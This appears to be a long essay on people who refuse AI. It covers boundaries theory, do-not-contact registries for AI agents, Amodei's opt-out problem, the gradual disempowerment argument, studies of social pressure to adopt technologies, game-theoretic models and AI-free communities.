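The AI researcher Andrew Critch argues in his *«Boundaries» Sequence*, a series of essays he began in 2022, that game theory lacks a concept of boundaries and that this leaves gaps in some approaches to AI alignment. Game theory describes what each party wants, but that alone does not determine what happens if they fail to agree. Boundaries help to determine it. If the clockmaker and the agent reach no agreement, each stays on their own side, and the clockmaker does not have to prove that a call would harm him.

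Critch also gives a more technical definition, which divides the world into the inside of a system, its environment, and a boundary between them. The system takes things in through the passive part of the boundary and acts through the active part. Ideally, the inside and the environment affect each other only through the boundary. One can measure departures from this ideal by how much knowing the state of the environment helps predict what will happen inside, when the states of the inside and the boundary are already known. If it doesn't help, nothing has bypassed the boundary.

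In the clockmaker's shop, the accounts and the workbench are inside the boundary, and the counter, telephone and letterbox are part of it. An agent would bypass the boundary if it broke into his accounts, but not if it phoned him, because he has the telephone to receive calls. The definition distinguishes communication from intrusion, but the clockmaker is trying to separate two kinds of communication that come through the same telephone.

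His refusal is hard to detect in this framework too. The framework measures what crosses the boundary, not whether he wants it to or what he gives up to keep it out. If he loses a third of his customers by turning AI away, less information reaches him, but little information also reaches a shop that few people have heard of. Critch's point about defaults is more useful to him because it does not depend on calculating his interests.

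Others have since developed the idea. In late 2022, the researcher David Dalrymple suggested using boundaries to specify what a powerful AI system must never violate, and researchers held workshops on the subject in 2024. This work was mostly about preventing catastrophes, and a rough definition of the boundaries around people's bodies and property may be enough for that. It does not appear to have produced a test for everyday cases, such as whether an AI agent may make a phone call.

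### How would a system recognize someone who refuses?

An AI system can avoid bothering people who don't want AI only if it can tell who they are, and finding out can itself be an intrusion. An AI that asks the clockmaker whether he minds talking to one has already contacted him. Guessing from his purchases, religion or social media posts would be worse, because an AI would have to profile someone who may want nothing to do with it.

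A public registry would avoid both problems. Americans have been able to put their phone numbers on a national Do Not Call list since 2003. It holds about 250 million numbers, and telemarketers must check it at least every 31 days. A similar list for AI agents to check would let the clockmaker refuse all of them at once. But dishonest callers could treat it as a list of working numbers. The Federal Trade Commission recommended against a national Do Not Email registry in 2004 partly because spammers might misuse it. The registry could also expose religious minorities if it included names or reasons. It should hold only numbers or addresses, and companies should have to check entries one at a time rather than download the whole list.

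The clockmaker could instead signal his refusal, for example in his voicemail greeting or on his website. He would not have to join a central list, and he could choose which AI calls to accept, such as those about deliveries but not repairs. Signals work poorly when nobody has to obey them. Web browsers once offered a Do Not Track setting, which most websites ignored. California now requires businesses to honor a similar setting, Global Privacy Control, as a request not to sell a visitor's data. A refusal signal for AI would probably need similar legal support. It would also have to reach the agent before the call, because the agent would hear a voicemail greeting only if the clockmaker didn't answer.

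The third possibility is that agents contact only people who have agreed to be contacted. People who refuse would then not have to do anything, and no one would need to know who they are.

| | What the refuser has to do | Who still gets unwanted contact | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry | Sign up once | People who never heard of it | A sensitive list that someone must protect |
| Signal | Post it wherever an agent might look | People whose signal an agent misses | A common format and a legal duty to obey |
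| No contact by default | Nothing | People whom agents contact in breach of the rule | Users lose calls that most recipients would accept |

Suppose that, with no way to opt out, agents would call 1,000 shops, 100 of which object. If 30 of those sign a registry, the other 70 still get a call. If half of the 70 post a signal that agents notice, 35 still get a call. A default of no contact protects all 100, but it also blocks 900 calls that nobody would have minded. That tradeoff is justified for messages to private individuals, since few people want to hear from a stranger's agent. A shop that publishes its number has invited calls from customers, so a first call is easier to defend if the agent immediately says that it is an AI and offers to have the customer call instead.

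The shop's first refusal then has to apply to other customers' agents too. If 600 people a year call the clockmaker and a quarter of them use agents, he would have to refuse 150 times. If those agents came from five developers, and each developer kept a list of businesses that had declined, he would have to refuse only five times. Each developer needs to store only his phone number and what he declined, and should use them only to honor his refusal. He also needs a simple way to remove the entry, because he may change his mind or sell the shop.

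Agents that work continuously make such lists more urgent. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes always-on agents called dots, which have their own computers and keep looking for ways to help. Users give dots goals and can write custom rules for them, and a separate check runs before a dot acts. A considerate user could write a rule against calling people who refuse AI. The clockmaker cannot write that rule for the user's dot, but the check could include whether he has already said no.

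The question of how to treat people who do not want AI does not arise on OpenAI's telephone line for ChatGPT, because the people who call it want to talk to an AI.

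## Whether refusal can last in a society run largely by AI

The clockmaker can turn away AI agents because enough customers still phone him themselves. If in twenty years nearly everyone leaves such errands to an agent, he will be just as free to turn agents away, but doing so could force him to close his shop.

### The opt-out problem

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, worries that people who decline AI could fall further behind. He calls this the "opt-out problem" in *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay on how powerful AI could improve the world. He argues that AI will help people make better decisions, but that those who most need the help may refuse it, as some people refuse vaccines. They would then make worse decisions than everyone else, including the decision to keep refusing AI. If this continued, it could create a "dystopian underclass".

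Amodei doesn't think it is ethical to coerce people. He proposes improving the public's understanding of science, perhaps with AI's help. He also suspects the problem will fade, because people often complain about a new technology but mostly adopt it when the choice is theirs. The technologies that societies do hold back, such as nuclear power, are usually subject to collective political decisions.

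The feedback loop depends on who refuses. Many non-users in the Italian survey cited a lack of skill, which is closer to exclusion than to refusal. The scientists, artists and software engineer who object on ethical grounds show no sign of being bad at making decisions. The loop is therefore a good reason to help people who feel shut out, but a weaker reason to worry about people who refuse after careful thought.

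Amodei also treats refusing AI and refusing what AI helps to invent as one problem. His most hopeful scenario for poor countries shows how much the difference matters. In it, their economies grow by 20% a year, half of it from economic decisions made with AI and half from the spread of new technologies such as medicines and crops. Suppose one country accepts both, and another buys the medicines and seeds but leaves its economic decisions to people. After ten years, their economies will have grown by these factors:

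Accepts both: 1.20¹⁰ ≈ 6.2

Accepts only the products: 1.10¹⁰ ≈ 2.6

The second country falls far behind the first but is still much richer than when it started. Similarly, an Amish patient could take a drug that AI discovered without dealing with an AI system. Someone who believes AI rests on a wrong might refuse the drug too, and she would give up much more.

Refusal will probably fade among most people, but it could last in communities. The Amish have done without cars for over a century, and their population has more than doubled since 2000.

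The opt-out problem justifies giving people accurate information, as when a doctor tells a patient what she loses by declining an AI reading of her scan. A campaign in which AI systems persuade people to accept AI would be harder to defend, because the companies that run those systems profit if it works. Teaching people more science would do little to persuade someone whose objection is moral.

Whether a refuser is owed compensation depends on how she falls behind. Suppose the bookkeeper earns $45,000 a year and pays $15,000 in rent. If her neighbors double their incomes with AI and nothing else changes, she has lost nothing, and it is hard to see why they would owe her anything. She has a much better claim if their new wealth pushes her rent up to $24,000, because she is then $9,000 a year worse off as a result of what other people did.

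A society should at least keep AI available to people who have refused it. This also answers the worst part of Amodei's worry, because a gap between people who use AI and people who don't is less alarming if they can change their minds. But living without AI has to remain an option too.

### How competition can remove the choice

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to think refusal may not last. It argues that people could lose control of their future without any AI system seizing power. Economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well today partly because they need people as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and as of 2025 workers' pay had accounted for around 60% of it for over a century. If AI can do what people do, these institutions will no longer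 need people in those roles.

The process starts with ordinary competition. Suppose one firm has accountants check every entry in a client's books and charges $6,000 a year, while a rival leaves the work to AI and charges $1,500. Most clients move to the rival, so the first firm has to copy the rival or close. Investors and students see this coming, so investors stop funding firms that rely on people and students stop training as accountants. After some years, a client willing to pay $6,000 for a human accountant may not find one.

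The effects then spread beyond the firm. People who earn less have less to spend, so businesses cater more to those with money, increasingly other businesses run by AI. These may outbid people for land and energy. The government comes to depend on taxes from AI profits, so it has less reason to listen to its citizens, as happens in some oil-rich states. It also can't easily slow down, because it fears countries that keep going.

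Kulveit and colleagues expect that staying away from AI will become harder as more of culture, including conversation and entertainment, takes place through it. Some parts of culture might become inaccessible without AI, just as people now need lawyers to deal with the courts. Laws that AI systems draft and interpret might also become too complex for anyone to follow without AI.

A government could pay people who can't find work, including those who refuse AI. Kulveit and colleagues point out that this only moves the problem, because people who live on state payments depend on a government that no longer needs them and could cut the payments with little harm to itself. Compensation for refusers would have the same weakness.

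Kulveit and colleagues distinguish losing influence from losing the means to live. In the milder case, people remain comfortable but no longer steer society. The paper compares this to many Indigenous cultures in North America, which produce more elaborate art and have stronger ties with one another than before, yet are marginal in the states around them. Some refusers might accept this, as the Amish, for example, have never tried to run the country. In the more extreme case, people can no longer afford land, energy or food, and no one who refuses AI could accept that.

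*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes this and similar scenarios and notes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. That assumption matters less for refusers than for humanity as a whole. An insurer can already replace its telephone staff with existing AI, and a customer who refuses to use AI would then have no person to call, even if progress stopped.

A better reason for doubt is that competition removes a choice only if some competitors are free to stop offering it. A law that requires every insurer to keep a clerk puts none of them at a disadvantage. Such a law works well within one country but less well between countries, where no common authority can impose it. Kulveit and colleagues would add that companies will use their growing wealth to lobby against such laws. They acknowledge that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

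### What social media did to people who stayed away

Much of this is a forecast, but economists have measured something similar in social media. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) used an experiment with more than 1,000 students in the United States to estimate what TikTok and Instagram are worth to college students, including those who don't use them.

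The students first said how much they would need to be paid to give up an app for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. They then answered again, assuming the researchers would also ask the other participants at their university to quit. Finally, they said what they would pay, or need to be paid, for all participants there to quit together. To encourage honest answers, the researchers told the students that they would later draw an offer at random, and that a student would receive it only if her answers implied she would accept it. The researchers' policy brief, *Product market traps in social media* (2026), gives the averages.

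| Average amount for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment users need to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment users need if others are asked to quit too | $39 | $37 |
| Amount users would pay for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |
| The same, with non-users included | $43 | $9 |

Users therefore want to be paid to leave TikTok, but they would pay to have it gone. The figures also give a rough estimate of what it is like to be the only one without it. Set the value of a campus with no TikTok at zero. Since the average user would pay $24 to get there, using TikTok among other users is worth −$24 to her. Quitting alone is $55 worse:

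−24 − 55 = −$79

She keeps using the app because −$24 is better than −$79. The same calculation for Instagram gives −$53. The calculation treats the average as one person and assumes that four weeks without the app on campus is like a world without it.

Students who didn't use the apps wanted them gone even more. Including these non-users raises the average amount students would pay to shut down TikTok from $24 to $43, so the non-users' average must be above $43. Among non-users, 83% would pay something to shut down TikTok and 56% to shut down Instagram. Only 5% of all respondents preferred a world without Maps, an app with no social side.

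These payments show that non-users dislike what others are doing, but not exactly why. Some probably feel left out, while others may disapprove of the apps or want their friends to look up from their phones. The answers are somewhat inconsistent, since 60% of TikTok users would pay to shut it down but only 33% said they would prefer a world without it. Students may also care more about missing out than older adults do. Even so, the results weaken Amodei's reassurance that most people adopt a technology in the end, since many may adopt it because everyone else has, while wishing that nobody had.

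The closest study of AI, *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2026), found that parents want AI tools for their teenagers much more when other teenagers have them. In the main experiment, described in detail in an earlier working paper, *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (2025), 993 American parents said what they would pay for a three-month AI subscription worth $60. The amount rose by $1.83 for every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of other teenagers who used AI. Going from 20% to 80% added about $11, an increase of more than 60%.

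Yet many of these parents would have preferred that no student be allowed to use AI. The share was 44% among those who had read only that AI helps with writing and language tasks, and 57% among those who had also read about an experiment in which students with unrestricted AI later did nearly 20% worse without it. Reading about the experiment changed what parents believed but had almost no effect on what they would pay. Some said they let their children use AI to keep them from falling behind.

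The study measures the pressure to join, not how teenagers fare without AI. It also covers only people who understood the payment method, since about half failed a test question and could not continue. But it shows that pressure to use AI already exists and that better information alone will not remove it.

Two of the policies that Bursztyn and colleagues suggest for social media would also help people who refuse AI. One is to look closely at features that mainly make life worse for people who stay away. TikTok, for example, hides comments from people without an account. Similarly, an AI meeting tool might send the minutes only to members who use its assistant. The bookkeeper's housing association could avoid that by emailing the minutes to everyone.

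The other is to let groups quit together. Lancaster's Amish households gave up their telephones together in 1910, so no family had to be the only one without a phone. On the TikTok figures, a user starts at −$24, falls to −$79 by quitting alone, and rises to zero if the whole campus quits. Avoiding the loss from quitting alone may be the main practical advantage of refusing as a community.

### A game in which people can decline to deal

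Could refusers also put pressure on everyone else? *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) uses game theory to study a related question. In its model, people meet at random, each with an AI agent that either cooperates or defects, meaning it takes advantage of the other side. The table gives one person's payoffs, using the paper's sample numbers.

| | The other side cooperates | The other side defects |
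|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | 3 (R) | 0 (S) |
| She defects | 5 (T) | 1 (P) |

Selfish people care only about these payoffs. Conditional cooperators get an extra 3 points of satisfaction, called b, when both sides cooperate, so they are willing to cooperate if they think the other side is at least 50% likely to. People can see which AI the other person uses, but not which type of person they are. A "moral" AI can only cooperate, while an unconstrained AI can cooperate or not.

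Suppose 40% of people are conditional cooperators. Without a moral AI, none of them would trust a stranger enough to cooperate, and everyone would earn 1. With it, 70% of the conditional cooperators adopt the moral AI, which is 28% of the population. Other conditional cooperators respond by cooperating with them, but selfish people exploit them:

Selfish people: 0.28 × 5 + 0.72 × 1 = 2.12

Conditional cooperators, on average: 0.7 × 1.2 + 0.3 × 1.56 ≈ 1.31

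Conditional cooperators with the moral AI earn 1.2, and the others earn 1.56. Ao and Wu assume that the type with higher payoffs becomes more common over time, so conditional cooperators decline toward one sixth of the population, and the use of moral AI falls toward zero.

Next, Ao and Wu let people decline to deal after seeing the other side's AI. If either declines, both receive a fallback payoff, o, which is more than 0 and less than 3. In one stable outcome, everyone uses the moral AI and refuses to deal with anyone who doesn't. They all earn 3, and if o is 0.5, a person who switches to an unconstrained AI gets only 0.5. Even selfish people cooperate, because they would otherwise have no partners.

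Unfortunately, refusal can also leave the people who use it poorer. Suppose only 10% are conditional cooperators, and that they alone use the moral AI and decline everyone else. This outcome is stable too:

Conditional cooperators: 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.75

Selfish people: 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.95

Ao and Wu prove that selfish people earn at least as much as conditional cooperators in every equilibrium. At best, refusal makes the two groups' earnings equal. The model does not determine which outcome a society will reach.

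A decent fallback for people who decline a deal can change how everyone else behaves. If the fallback in the last example were 0.9 instead of 0.5, a selfish person would earn 0.99 by keeping her unconstrained AI and 1.11 by adopting the moral one, so she would switch.

Everyone in this model uses AI and refuses only partners who use a certain kind, which is much narrower than refusing AI altogether. A person who dealt only with people who use no AI would have to decline almost everyone and rely mostly on the fallback. The model also doesn't let people look for a better partner, whereas real refusers can move closer to one another.

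People sometimes pay to penalize AI users. *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026) reports an experiment in which 491 participants could spend their own money to reduce the earnings of others who had already completed a task. On average, they destroyed 36% of the earnings of those who had relied entirely on a language model. The participants punished AI users rather than refusing to deal with them, but the result suggests that disapproval can disadvantage AI users even where competition rewards AI use.

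### Could refusers have places of their own?

If refusing AI is easier among other refusers, people who refuse it might want communities where nobody uses it. The philosopher Robert Nozick defends such communities in general terms in the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He argues that no single way of life is best for everyone, so a good society would be a framework in which people can found, join and leave many kinds of communities. A minimal state would protect everyone from force, theft and fraud and would enforce contracts. It could not ban AI just because some people dislike it, but a community could ban AI among its own members.

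Nozick's framework forbids people from forcing their vision of the good life on others but allows persuasion. Amodei could accept it, since he rejects coercion and hopes that refusers will change their minds. The Amish could too, since they mostly want their own communities to exist and seldom seek converts.

In the essay *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), the blogger Scott Alexander imagines communities with very different rules under a central government that keeps them from invading one another, deals with harms that cross their borders, and makes sure children know they can leave. The physicist Max Tegmark applies a similar idea to AI in *Life 3.0* (2017). One of his scenarios divides the world into zones for machines, zones for humans and machines together, and zones for humans only, where machines as intelligent as people are banned.

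Such a community first needs land, and owning it may not be enough. Suppose an Amish family farms 80 acres worth $15,000 an acre, or $1.2 million. If companies looking for data center sites push the price to $45,000 an acre, the farm is worth $3.6 million. The parents can stay, particularly if the state taxes farmland based on what it yields as a farm, as US states commonly do. But their children could not buy farms with what they earn by farming. To last, a community would need to hold land in common that outsiders cannot bid for.

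Nozick's own theory gives some support for protecting that land. He holds that people may not acquire property in a way that leaves others worse off than if it had stayed unowned, and his example is someone who takes the only water hole in a desert. It is unclear how far this rule extends, since a company that buys one field at the farmer's asking price has not taken all the land that others need. The case for protection is stronger if AI-run businesses end up buying most of the land and energy that people need.

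A small community can't defend itself against an army that uses AI, so it has to rely on a state that uses AI too. This doesn't make its refusal insincere. The Amish don't serve in the military, but they live under its protection. Yet protecting a community gives the state power over it, and a government under pressure from rivals may want the community's land or electricity.

People who live without AI may struggle to sell what they make. Suppose a carpenter takes 30 hours to make a table and wants to earn $25 an hour. He has to charge $750 plus materials, while a factory run by AI sells a similar table for $150. He can make a living only if enough people will pay more than five times as much for something a person made. Such buyers exist today, but most of them live on wages. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that wages will shrink, these buyers could become unable to afford his tables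 even if they still want them.

He also has to decide whether to sell to a customer who uses an AI agent. If he refuses, he is left with the fallback from Ao and Wu's model. If he accepts, he could let an outside partner handle the orders, as some Amish businesses do now. Complete separation is possible only for a community that produces nearly everything it needs, including medicine, and few refusers would want to live that way.

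A community without AI would still suffer from an engineered disease or an AI system that damaged the power grid or the water supply, so it should keep its vote on how everyone else uses AI. It may also put outsiders at risk, as New York argued about unvaccinated Amish pupils, so it can't expect to be exempt from every common rule. Exemptions can also come with conditions. Since 1965, for example, US law has let self-employed Amish people stay out of Social Security if they give up its benefits.

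Finally, people who live without AI must be able to rejoin the wider society. The right to leave their community does little for a 25-year-old who cannot open a bank account, see a doctor or apply for work without AI tools she has never used. Helping her is affordable. If 50 people a year left a community of 5,000 and each received $40,000 in housing and training, the cost would be $2 million a year, or 20 cents per person in a country of 10 million.

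### Can an AI protect people who want nothing from it?

In Nozick's framework, a state run by human officials protects the communities. In a society run largely by AI, AI systems would do much of that work, including protecting people who reject them.

Indian law already protects one community that wants no contact, the Sentinelese, by forbidding outsiders to approach their small island in the Bay of Bengal. After the 2004 tsunami, a coast guard helicopter flew over to check for survivors, and a man on the beach aimed an arrow at it. India had good reason to check, but the flight was still an intrusion.

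Suppose a valley community has banned AI, and an AI system manages a dam upstream. It would have to keep the dam safe and keep companies, drones and other AI systems out of the valley. It should watch for danger from outside the valley, not through cameras in people's homes. If it needed to tell the residents something, it should send a person. It should let anyone leave. And it should not try to make the valley richer, healthier or more favorable to AI, even if no one would notice.

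Suppose an AI system that runs a dam predicts a flood in a valley where people live without AI. If it can prevent the flood by releasing water slowly, it should, because the dam has to be run somehow and this doesn't require anyone in the valley to deal with AI. If it can't, it should send someone to warn the residents. The community could agree in advance which dangers it wants to hear about and who should deliver the warnings. Some members may object to any warning based on an AI prediction, but their neighbors and children have a strong claim to hear it.

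This protection can itself become AI mediation. Keeping the dam from failing hardly counts, because the system does not come between the residents and anything they need or do. But if it screened their mail for fraud, checked each visitor at the road or decided which medicines were safe to let in, it would be controlling what reaches them and making decisions on their behalf, perhaps more thoroughly than any chatbot. In a community that has refused AI, people can and should do most of that work themselves.

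Individuals will still be unable to decline some AI protection. A missile defense that covers a resident's neighbors has to cover her too, just as a pacifist can't opt out of living in a defended country. She can reasonably ask for limits on it and a say in setting them, but not for everyone around her to go without it.

Trust is the greater difficulty. People who don't use AI would struggle to check whether a system is staying within its limits, so they would need human inspectors who understand it and answer to them. They would also have little to offer in return for protection. The United States broke many treaties with Native nations once settlers wanted their land, and a valley where people live without AI may one day be a good site for a power plant. The people who control an AI system might want the valley even though the system has no need to, and they could change its instructions.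 The community would need terms that nobody can change without its consent, and courts with human judges who can enforce them.
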